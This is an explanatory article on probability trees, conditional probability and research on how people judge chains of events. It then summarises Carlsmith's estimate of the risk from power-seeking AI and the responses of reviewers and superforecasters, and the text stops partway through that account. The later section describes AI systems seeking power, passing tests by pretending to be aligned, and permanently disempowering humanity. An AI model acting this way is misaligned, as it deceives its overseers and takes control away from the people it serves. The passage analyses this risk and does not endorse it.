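# Probability Trees: Multiplying Conditional Estimates Along the Branches of a Scenario

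## How a probability tree is built and calculated

A probability tree is a diagram of successive events in which each branch carries the probability of that event given the branches before it. It helps people estimate the probability of an outcome that would have to come about in steps when they have no record of similar cases to count. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues, 1977), a manual for the US Defense Department, gives the example of a coup. An analyst asked without preparation for the probability of a coup in some country this year has little to go on, but may have fairly definite views about the economy, how much support a particular general has, and whether a neighbour is threatening to attack. To combine judgments like these into one number, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each route through the tree and adds the results for the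 routes that end in a coup.

Intelligence analysts were learning this arithmetic long before the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used it to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Jones, who had run the CIA's analytic training branch, included tree diagrams among the fourteen problem-solving methods in *The Thinker's Toolkit* (1995, revised 1998). The Defense Intelligence Agency uses *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) to accompany its training courses, and acknowledges in it that some of the techniques were adapted from Jones's book, without identifying which. The primer's entry "Event Trees" explains how to draw the diagram, and "Subjective Probability" explains how to assign probabilities to its branches.

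Heuer and Pherson's *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2020), a catalogue of sixty-six methods, gives trees a smaller place. The chapter on decision support has a heading for "Decision Trees", but no heading mentions probability trees or event trees. This may be because Heuer and Pherson separate structured techniques, which people without statistical training can use, from quantitative methods that use experts' subjective probabilities. They make this distinction in passages from an earlier edition, which *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* reproduces. A tree with numbers on its branches is closer to the quantitative methods. Heuer had also warned in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that people judge the likelihood of scenarios poorly.

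The names vary from book to book. *Intelligence Analysis Fundamentals* (Garner and McGlynn, 2018) describes an event tree as a probability tree with an initiating event, mitigating events and consequences added, and uses "probability tree" and "decision tree" almost interchangeably. It is better to keep those two terms apart, because a decision tree includes points at which its user chooses what to do, and it puts a value on each end point so that the user can compare the options. In a probability tree, every branch is an event outside the user's control, including an adversary's decisions, and the result is a probability.

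### Drawing the branches

An analyst following the Defense Intelligence Agency's procedure first lists the possible answers to the question, before writing down any numbers. The answers must be mutually exclusive (no two can be true together) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must be true). Barclay and colleagues apply both requirements at every node, the point from which branches fan out, and their examples show how easily a sensible-looking list can break them. In one example, an analyst estimating the speed of a new Russian aircraft draws three branches: above 1,000 mph, between 800 and 1,200 mph, and below 800 mph. An aircraft that flies at 1,100 mph belongs on two of them. In another, an analyst asks whether the Soviet Union has aimed a missile at the United States or at Europe, and leaves out the rest of the world.

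Missing outcomes are harder to fix than overlapping ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns that an intelligence failure can follow when an adversary picks an option the analyst did not foresee. A branch for "anything else" makes the list formally complete and is usually worth drawing, but the analyst then has to estimate the probability of events that nobody has described.

Next the analyst picks the events, factors or decisions that most influence the answer and puts them in order, by time or by cause. Each one becomes a stage in the chain of events. The analyst also defines every option at every stage clearly enough to recognise it if it happens. The analyst then draws the tree from left to right, with one branch for each realistic way the first event could go and more branches from the end of each of those. In the agency's example, a country that has bought some equipment might use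 it as intended, take it apart to copy it, or sell it for scrap. A complete route from the first node to an end point is called a path.

The analyst assigns probabilities last. Each is a number between 0 and 1, and those on the branches leaving any one node must add up to 1. If they don't, the branches overlap, one is missing, or the analyst's judgments contradict each other. For analysts who struggle to name a figure, the agency suggests dividing a circle into slices, or giving each possibility points according to how strongly they believe it and then dividing by the total. The agency argues for using figures because phrases such as "very likely" are imprecise, and an analyst can exploit that imprecision to favour a position already taken.

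The tree is useful even without the final probability. At each decision point, the agency has analysts list the signs that would indicate which way events had gone, and they use those lists to plan intelligence collection.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

After the first stage, every number on the tree is a conditional probability, which is the probability of an event assuming that certain other events have happened. It is written P(B | A) and read as "the probability of B given A". An unconditional probability assumes nothing about the other stages. Barclay and colleagues tell whoever fills in the tree to judge each branch as if everything on the path leading up to it had definitely happened. The earlier events may be very doubtful, but the probabilities on the earlier branches already include that doubt, so it should not be counted again.

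(They add that, strictly speaking, every probability is conditional, since it depends on who is making the estimate and what that person knows. "Unconditional" is a convenient shorthand.)

The University of Warwick's *Refresher* (2025), a handout for new statistics students, has the formal definition:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability that two events both happen:

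P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

To bring in a third event, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same step again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

By the chain rule, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along its branches, each conditional on all the events before it. The rule holds for any number of stages. Because it is a theorem, it does not require the stages to be independent or each stage to cause the next. If the product for a path is wrong, the error comes from the probabilities that were multiplied.

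The chain rule also holds in any order. An analyst could start with the final event and work backwards, and with consistent numbers the product would be the same. Following time or cause helps because people usually find it easier to judge what would follow from a strike vote than whether a closure resulted from one.

When several paths lead to the same outcome, the probability of that outcome is the sum of the probabilities of those paths. The probabilities can be added because any two paths split at some node, where the branches are mutually exclusive, so the two paths cannot both happen. The Defense Intelligence Agency describes the probability of a hypothesis more loosely, as a function of the probabilities of its scenarios. That function is addition when the scenarios are separate paths through one tree.

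### A worked example: will the port close?

Suppose an analyst has to estimate the probability that a port will close in the next three months, meaning that no ship unloads for three days running. The dockers' union is about to vote on a strike, and the analyst gives a vote to strike a probability of 0.6. If the union votes to strike, its leaders and the employers will hold talks, which the analyst thinks have a 0.5 chance of failing. If the talks fail, the analyst gives the port a 0.8 chance of closing. If they succeed, the port has a 0.1 chance of closing anyway, for example because some dockers reject the deal. If the union votes against a strike, there are no talks, and only something like a storm or an accident would close the port, with a probability of 0.05.

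The tree has six paths:

| Strike vote | Talks | Port | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fail | Closes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Yes | Fail | Stays open | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Yes | Succeed | Closes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Yes | Succeed | Stays open | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| No | None held | Closes | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 |
| No | None held | Stays open | 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.38 |

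The six probabilities add up to 1, as they must. Three of the paths end in a closure, so the probability that the port closes is 0.24 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.29.

If 1,000 ports were in the same position, the union would vote to strike at 600 of them. Talks would fail at 300 of those, and 240 of the 300 would close. Another 30 would close even though talks succeeded, and 20 would close where the union had not voted to strike. In total, 290 of the 1,000 ports would close.

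The three closure figures, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, do not have to add up to 1 because each assumes a different history. Only the probabilities of branches that leave the same node must add up to 1. The University of Warwick lists confusing the two cases among the common mistakes with conditional probabilities.

Another mistake on the Warwick list is reversing a conditional probability. In this tree, the probability of a strike vote followed by a port closure is 0.27 (0.24 + 0.03). The probability of closure given a strike vote is therefore 0.27 / 0.6, or 0.45, while the probability of a strike vote given closure is 0.27 / 0.29, or about 0.93. An analyst who saw that nearly all past closures followed strike votes, and concluded that a strike vote nearly always closes a port, would overestimate the probability of closure by a factor of about two.

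Someone who considers only the main story, in which the union votes to strike, the talks fail and the port closes, would multiply along that path and get 0.24. This is the correct probability of that story, but only a lower bound on the probability that the port closes, because the other routes to closure can only add to it. In this example they add just 0.05, because the analyst gave them low probabilities. If the port were old and badly maintained, and closed in half of the cases with no strike vote, that path would contribute 0.20 instead of 0.02, and the total would rise to 0.47 with no change to the main path.

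With only the three numbers on the main path, the probability that the port closes could be anything from 0.24 to 0.94. A strike vote and failed talks occur together with probability 0.3, and the port closes in most of those cases. The three numbers don't cover the other 0.7, where the port might close in none of the cases or in all of them. An analyst who reports the product of a single path as the probability of the outcome has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the outcome never happens on any other path.

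A complete tree does not guarantee a better answer than a guess. In their handbook, Barclay and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary weather forecaster who first guesses that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.60. The forecaster then draws a tree with two stages before the rain, air pressure and wind direction. The path through low pressure, north-westerly winds and rain has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. Three other paths also end in rain, with probabilities of 0.168, 0.048 and 0.024, so the total is 0.74. Barclay and colleagues call this figure "probably more accurate" than the guess, but they offer no weather records to support the claim. The exercise does show that the forecaster's opinions were inconsistent, because the estimates on the tree imply a 0.74 chance of rain, not 0.60. The forecaster has to revise either the guess or the tree.

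### Multiplying unconditional figures

The chain rule is easy to misuse, because the wrong numbers can look just as reasonable as the right ones. Suppose a manager splits the port question among three colleagues and asks each for one probability. The first has to say how likely the union is to vote to strike, and answers 0.6. The second has to say how likely it is that talks will take place and fail. Talks happen only after a strike vote, so the correct answer is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The third has to say how likely the port is to close, and correctly answers 0.29. The manager multiplies:

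0.6 × 0.3 × 0.29 ≈ 0.05

The true probability of the main path is 0.24, nearly five times as high. All three colleagues answered their questions correctly, but the second had already allowed for the chance that the union would not vote to strike, and the third for every way the port might stay open. Multiplying their answers therefore counts the same doubts more than once. The product is also far too low as an estimate of the probability of closure, which the third colleague had already given.

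Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the right result when the stages are independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one would not change the probability of another. Stages can be dependent even when neither causes the other, as an example from Barclay and colleagues shows. One of them, without looking, gives a probability of 0.6 that a wristwatch reads within five minutes of three o'clock. Learning that somebody else's watch reads 2:58 raises the probability to 0.95. Neither watch affects the other, but they agree because both track the time. Similarly, two stages in a forecast can depend on each other because an earlier condition, such as a recession or an unpopular government, makes both more likely.

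Unconditional figures make the answer too low when each event makes the next more likely, as at the port, and too high when each makes the next less likely. The second case arises in a University of Warwick example, which uses a bag of seven red marbles and three blue ones. The probability of drawing two reds without putting the first back is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 0.47. Using the unconditional 7/10 for both draws gives 0.49, which is too high because drawing one red marble makes the next less likely to be red.

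Careless notation can cause this error without the reader noticing. On the probability tree in Garner and McGlynn's textbook, the third branch is labeled P(c1 | a1b1), which shows that its probability depends on the first two events. On their event tree, the label for success at the fourth event is the same whether the third event succeeded or failed. A student who follows that diagram literally will use the same probability in both places, which is correct only if the fourth event doesn't depend on the third.

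The manager could have avoided the problem by asking the second colleague, "If the union has voted to strike, how likely are the talks to fail?" and the third, "If the union has voted to strike and the talks have failed, how likely is the port to close?" Their answers would then be 0.5 and 0.8, and the product of all three estimates would be 0.24.

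## What experiments show about judging chains of events

People asked to judge a chain of events as a whole usually do not multiply the probabilities of the individual events. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer considers a scenario of three events, each with a 70 percent chance of happening. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, and a fourth event at 70 percent lowers the figure to 24 percent. People may instead roughly average the probabilities, which gives 70 percent however many events there are. For someone who averages, adding a detail more plausible than the rest of the scenario can make the whole scenario seem more likely.

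Heuer's rule is to multiply the probabilities of "each individual event", without the word "conditional". This works only if the events are independent or if each 70 percent is the probability given that the earlier events have happened. If the figures are unconditional and the analyst knows nothing about how the events depend on each other, the probability of all three could be anything from 10 to 70 percent. It is 70 percent if the three always happen together, and 10 percent if at most one of them ever fails to happen, because the three 30 percent chances of failure then add up to 90 percent. Heuer's other rule, that a scenario cannot be more probable than its least probable event, holds either way.

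A second example in the chapter has the same ambiguity. Heuer says that an event with a 5 percent chance of happening in the coming month has a 60 percent chance of happening within a year. That is correct if the event can happen only once and its unconditional probability is 5 percent for each month. If 5 percent is instead the chance in each month given that the event has not happened yet, the chance within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

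Heuer also describes people who simplify a scenario by assuming that some of its probable events have already happened, which leaves part of the uncertainty out of their estimate. The same assumption does no harm on a probability tree, because the probabilities on the earlier branches account for that uncertainty.

### Compound events and the conjunction fallacy

Gambles make it possible to test people's intuitions against known odds. Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), had people choose between a bet on one event and a bet on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the bets:

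| Bet | How the player wins | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Draws a red marble from a bag that is 50 percent red | 0.50 |
| Conjunctive | Draws red seven times running from a bag that is 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time | 0.48 |
| Disjunctive | Draws red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red, replacing the marble each time | 0.52 |

A conjunction is true only if all its parts are true, and a disjunction is true if at least one part is. Most people preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and the simple one to the disjunctive one, so they picked the worse bet both times. The chances of winning differed by only two percentage points in each comparison, so the mistakes would have cost the players little. Tversky and Kahneman attribute these mistakes to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of success on a single draw, 90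 percent or 10 percent, and adjust it too little. They expect anchoring to make planners too optimistic, since a plan usually succeeds only if every step works. They also expect it to make people underestimate the risk of failure in something like a nuclear reactor, which can malfunction if any one essential component fails.

The same two psychologists later studied the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone. In their best-known problem, they described a woman called Linda in a way that suggested she was a feminist. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85 percent chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Statistical training made the error less common. When the psychologists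 asked for ratings on a nine-point scale, 82 percent of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Knowledge of the subject did not help much. In a medical version, an average of 91 percent of physicians ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

The experiment most like a forecasting tree took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second probability can't be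 higher than the first, because an invasion followed by a suspension is one of the ways a suspension could happen. But the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14 percent when the question mentioned only the suspension and 0.47 percent when it included the invasion. The forecasters also gave a higher estimate for a dramatic rise in oil prices together with a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption (0.36 percent) than for the fall in consumption, whatever its cause (0.22 percent).

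No forecaster saw both versions of a question, so none could notice the contradiction. The psychologists suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the higher conditional figure then anchors their estimate of the two together. The forecasters were asked for the probability of a whole path on a probability tree, but may have given something closer to the number on its last branch.

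This is a different explanation from Heuer's. An average of two probabilities always lies between them, so averaging can't explain why, in a problem about a student runner, 48 percent of the 96 participants ranked a combination of two events above both of the events in it. Averaging may still explain some errors, particularly when people receive the separate probabilities as numbers. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two, which fits averaging.

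Some of the apparent errors may be misunderstandings. Hertwig and co-authors (2008) point out that "and" has several ordinary meanings, including "and then", and that people may not read it as a logician would. A forecaster in Istanbul who took the question to be how likely a suspension was if Russia invaded Poland could reasonably have given a higher answer. The psychologists did check for misreadings in other problems. In a medical problem, 60 of 62 physicians confirmed that they had not taken the listed symptom to be the patient's only one. That rules out one misreading of the medical problem, but it doesn't show how forecasters read the question about Poland.

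The error rate also depends heavily on the question. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that people commit the fallacy at least 80 percent of the time for some events and very rarely for others. The fallacy is much less common when people estimate how many of a definite number of cases would fit each description, which is a good reason to check a tree by imagining 1,000 ports. Practice seems to help less. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), after people gained more experience with the separate events, their estimates of the combinations followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high.

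### Missing branches and unpacked events

Drawing a tree does not prevent errors of this kind, because judgments also depend on which branches the tree shows. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged on each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

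The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but that category grew by only half the required amount, and people who were not mechanics did considerably worse. The two groups' answers were therefore inconsistent, though the result doesn't show which group was closer to the real causes of breakdowns. Still, an analyst who adds a branch for "anything else" to make a tree complete will probably give it too little probability.

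Tversky and Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. "Unpacking" a description into particular cases usually raises its judged probability. For instance, people give a higher figure for death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than for death from "natural causes". Unpacking the alternative usually lowers the judged probability of the original event. The theory also predicts that when people judge three or more exclusive possibilities separately, the numbers will add up to more than 1, while the numbers for only two possibilities should add up to exactly 1.

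Both effects could change the estimate for a port closure. If the analyst replaces "something else closes the port" with a list of storms, accidents, power cuts and sabotage, the estimate will probably go up. If the analyst lists the ways a strike could be averted, it will probably go down. A chain of stages also lists points at which the scenario could fail, so it may work like an unpacked description of failure.

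Later experiments make it harder to assume that estimates always err in the same direction. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports some sets of estimates that added up to more than they should and others that added up to less. Estimates can add up to too little even when there are only two possibilities. In a 1999 experiment by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the reverse. The average answers added up to less than 1, perhaps because neither group knew much that supported the statement it was judging.

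### Does decomposition improve accuracy?

Decomposition means splitting one hard estimate into several smaller ones and combining them. In an early experiment, reported in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave about half of 151 people a problem in its direct form and the rest a decomposed version. Decomposition produced better judgments, especially on problems that people knew little about.

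MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting a problem into parts to be multiplied had improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was an extreme and very uncertain value, but not on six problems without those features. They studied estimates of unknown quantities, which is a different task from judging the probability of an event such as a coup. A person who has no idea how large a quantity is can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, studied another task, judging whole probability distributions, which spread a judgment over a range of possible values.

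Two studies come closer to the probability tree, and they disagree. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) had 36 people forecast real events, including combinations of events that they judged directly. The researchers also calculated probabilities for the combinations from the participants' unconditional and conditional estimates, much as one would along a path. The calculated probabilities were no better calibrated than the direct judgments, meaning that they matched the frequency of the events no more closely, and they were no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Wright and colleagues concluded that people may do as well by judging a complex combination directly.

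Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher got a better result for decomposition in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. If A is the statement in question and B is the related event, the calculation is:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

The estimates that went through a related event were more accurate, and they were also more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers think this is because combining several judgments reduces random errors and makes the final figures less extreme.

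The two studies used different questions and different people, but the arithmetic may also explain part of the difference in their results. The formula above is a weighted average. If B has a probability of 0.5 and the student's figure for P(A | B) is too high by 0.1, the answer is too high by only 0.05, and an equal error in the other direction in P(A | not B) would cancel it. When a forecaster multiplies along a single path, errors in the same direction compound. If each of three stages has a probability of 0.7 and the forecaster gives 0.8 for each, the product is 0.51 instead of 0.34, about 50 percent too high. So the business students' results are better evidence for drawing a complete tree than for multiplying down one branch of it.

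*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for tests of whether multiplying the probabilities of several necessary conditions improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. Its title is a fair summary of the research it covers. The main source is a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. The successes they report mostly involve time series, for example separating a trend from seasonal variation. The review also repeats a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the smaller questions are less familiar than the original one, or so numerous that the forecaster gets tired. The post's title was changed after a commenter objected that the evidence against decomposition was equally weak.

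The author also suggested a simple experiment, in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, choosing at random each time whether to decompose the question. The author thought it would take less than six hours. That seems like little time to spend on testing such a common method, although 70 forecasts would probably detect only a large difference.

### Reviews of structured techniques

The evidence is no stronger for the wider family of structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step methods that intelligence agencies teach to make reasoning explicit and reduce bias. For the RAND Corporation report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in method. None of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few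 relevant studies were old and had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved analysts' accuracy in the first of two experiments but made little difference in the second. Another experiment tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. This method reduced the tendency to favour confirming evidence only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

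Artner and colleagues also mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to outline several possible futures, not to predict. This is a reasonable defence of scenarios, but it doesn't apply when someone puts probabilities on the branches. In RAND's own pilot study, the intelligence publications that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes than the others. That is a benefit, but the study did not measure whether their judgments were more often right.

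The US National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) is more favourable to methods based on probability. Its committee wanted every technique tested in conditions as close as possible to those that analysts face. One objection it lists to the analysis of competing hypotheses is that the method ignores how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. The committee recommended that all analysts learn the basics of probability theory and decision analysis, and pointed out that students with similar abilities routinely do. It was confident that analysts could do the calculations, but the experiments on decomposition leave unsettled whether a tree makes their forecasts more accurate.

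### Choosing questions with a tree

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute described "conditional trees", whose branches are used to find informative questions as well as to multiply probabilities. A question is informative if learning the answer would change the forecast a great deal. This is similar to what decision analysts call the value of information, which the National Research Council describes as how much better a decision could be with a piece of information than without it.

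The port example shows how to compare two questions. The analyst starts with a 0.29 probability of closure. If the union votes to strike, which has a probability of 0.6, the figure rises to 0.45, and if it votes against, the figure falls to 0.05. The average size of the change is:

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24 ≈ 0.19

The other question is whether talks will take place and fail, which has a probability of 0.3. A yes would raise the probability of closure to 0.8, and a no would lower it to about 0.07. The average change is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.22, or about 0.31. This question is more informative, but its answer comes later, so an analyst who needs an early warning might still prefer to watch the vote. Learning who will be the port's next manager might change the estimate by only a percentage point or two, so the analyst could leave that question out.

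Errors in the probabilities matter less for this use of a tree than for multiplying, because the analyst can be somewhat wrong about all of them and still put the questions in the right order. Two people who disagree about the final figure can also use the tree to find the branch where their estimates differ.

### A vivid story and a list of stages

Someone who judges a detailed story as a whole will probably overestimate its probability, as the forecasters in Istanbul did, especially if each event seems to cause the next. Writing out the stages and multiplying corrects that error, but the result can then be too high or too low. If the right conditional probability at each of four stages is 0.7, the probability of the whole path is 0.24. A forecaster who estimates 0.8 at every stage gets 0.41, and one who estimates 0.6 gets 0.13.

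Stage estimates could plausibly be too high or too low. Heuer warns that constructing a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and so makes it seem more probable, which would raise the estimates. But a forecaster who considers what could go wrong at every stage is unpacking the alternative, which should lower the estimates by Tversky and Koehler's account. Underestimating the stages is one way to commit what the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone reaches a misleadingly low probability by listing many stages and multiplying their estimates.

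## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI risk and how forecasters answered it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a widely discussed estimate of the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by permanently taking power away from humanity. Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and made it public in April 2021. He multiplies the probabilities of six premises, which form a single path through a probability tree. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

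Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They are also capable of agentic planning, so they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Finally, they have strategic awareness, meaning they understand reasonably well what gaining or keeping power would allow them to do. Carlsmith worries that a system whose objectives are slightly wrong may have a reason to seek power, because power is useful for achieving almost any objective.

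| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
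| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The figure for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by other research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He doesn't defend it in the report, and encourages readers who disagree to use their own.

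Carlsmith gives the incentives premise 80 percent because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks that people want AI to do. Training might also produce these properties whether or not anyone wants them. The other 20 percent mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safer ones.

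Carlsmith found it much harder to judge how difficult alignment would be. Developers using current methods select systems that behave well on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, so he expects a fully aligned system to be very difficult to build. But the premise concerns only the situations that a system would actually meet. Developers may be able to limit what a system can do and train away most of its tendencies to seek power, and ordinary testing should expose many of the remaining problems. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but Carlsmith thinks this would require a particular pattern of incentives and that developers will probably be looking for such deception.

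If the first three premises are true, some developers will be tempted to deploy misaligned systems. Carlsmith puts 65 percent on high-impact failures mainly because he expects the less cautious developers to do so and put pressure on the rest. However, smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

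A trillion dollars of damage is equivalent to about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than humanity losing control of its future. Carlsmith thinks the world might still correct the problem at that point, but would be in a bad position after letting things go so far, so he gives disempowerment a 40 percent probability. He says he hasn't thought much about the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He loosely defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach, and thinks that losing power permanently and unintentionally would very probably qualify.

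### How stable is the 5 percent?

Carlsmith tested how much the result changes when the premises are given different probabilities. Low estimates for all six gave about 1 percent, and high estimates gave about 40 percent. If all six premises had the same probability, it would be 46 percent in the low case and 86 percent in the high case. Carlsmith's central estimate also varied between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and recent thoughts.

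He also tried a version with only three premises. APS systems become feasible (65 percent), alignment is much harder than misalignment (35 percent), and deployed systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20 percent):

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

The 35 percent is lower than the 40 percent in the longer version because it doesn't assume strong incentives. Together, the two versions imply a probability for alignment difficulty when incentives are weak:

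0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35

Carlsmith's figures imply a probability of only 15 percent when the incentives to build the systems are weak. This fits his explanation that misaligned systems are then less likely to look attractive to deploy.

The two totals are slightly inconsistent. The short version includes every scenario in the long one, plus some without strong incentives, so its total should be at least as high, but it is 4.6 percent, compared with 5.1 for the long version. Carlsmith regards differences of this size as noise, which is fair when the plausible range runs from 1 to 40 percent. The agreement between the versions is still weak evidence for the estimate, because the same person chose both sets of numbers and already knew the first total when choosing the second set. Carlsmith also doubts that the exercise removes much bias.

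Carlsmith also wrote positive versions of the argument, in which each premise says that things go well. These give about a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but that result was virtually guaranteed because each figure is 100 percent minus its counterpart in the negative version.

The product covers only one path to the outcome, so it is a lower bound on the outcome's probability. For instance, a developer might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios like these. He is also cautious about the estimate as a whole, because detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong and because the people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it already.

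In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, not the revised probability for each premise. Doubling the estimate for the alignment difficulty premise to 80 percent would be enough to reach it, but so would raising the first five premises to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, so two people could agree on the total and still disagree widely about how likely individual premises are.

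### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked people to review a draft, and Carlsmith published the reviews, with permission, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. One reviewer, an academic economist, declined to have their review made public. The twelve invited reviewers whose estimates are public gave overall probabilities from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used three stages). The median was just under 3 percent, but the range is so wide that the median is a poor guide to what a typical reviewer thought.

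The estimates for individual premises are more informative than the totals. Thorstad's total is so small mainly because he gave the premise about alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1 percent and the one about disempowerment 0.5 percent. He gave the last premise 98 percent, slightly more than Carlsmith did.

Two reviewers also reached the same total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both put the risk at 2 percent. Wallace thought there was only a 10 percent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95 percent chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer put the same two probabilities at 90 percent and 10 percent. If APS systems appeared next year, Wallace would have to raise his risk estimate sharply, while the engineer's would barely change.

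Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to about 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he attributed the difference partly to the multiple-stage fallacy.

### The superforecasters

Many of the invited reviewers already worked on AI risk or related philosophy. To get a different set of opinions, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

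Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, gave their estimates in September 2022 without consulting each other. One answered "20% or around 0%", and the rest gave totals from effectively zero to 15 percent. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and where others could add forecasts. After a last round of updates in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

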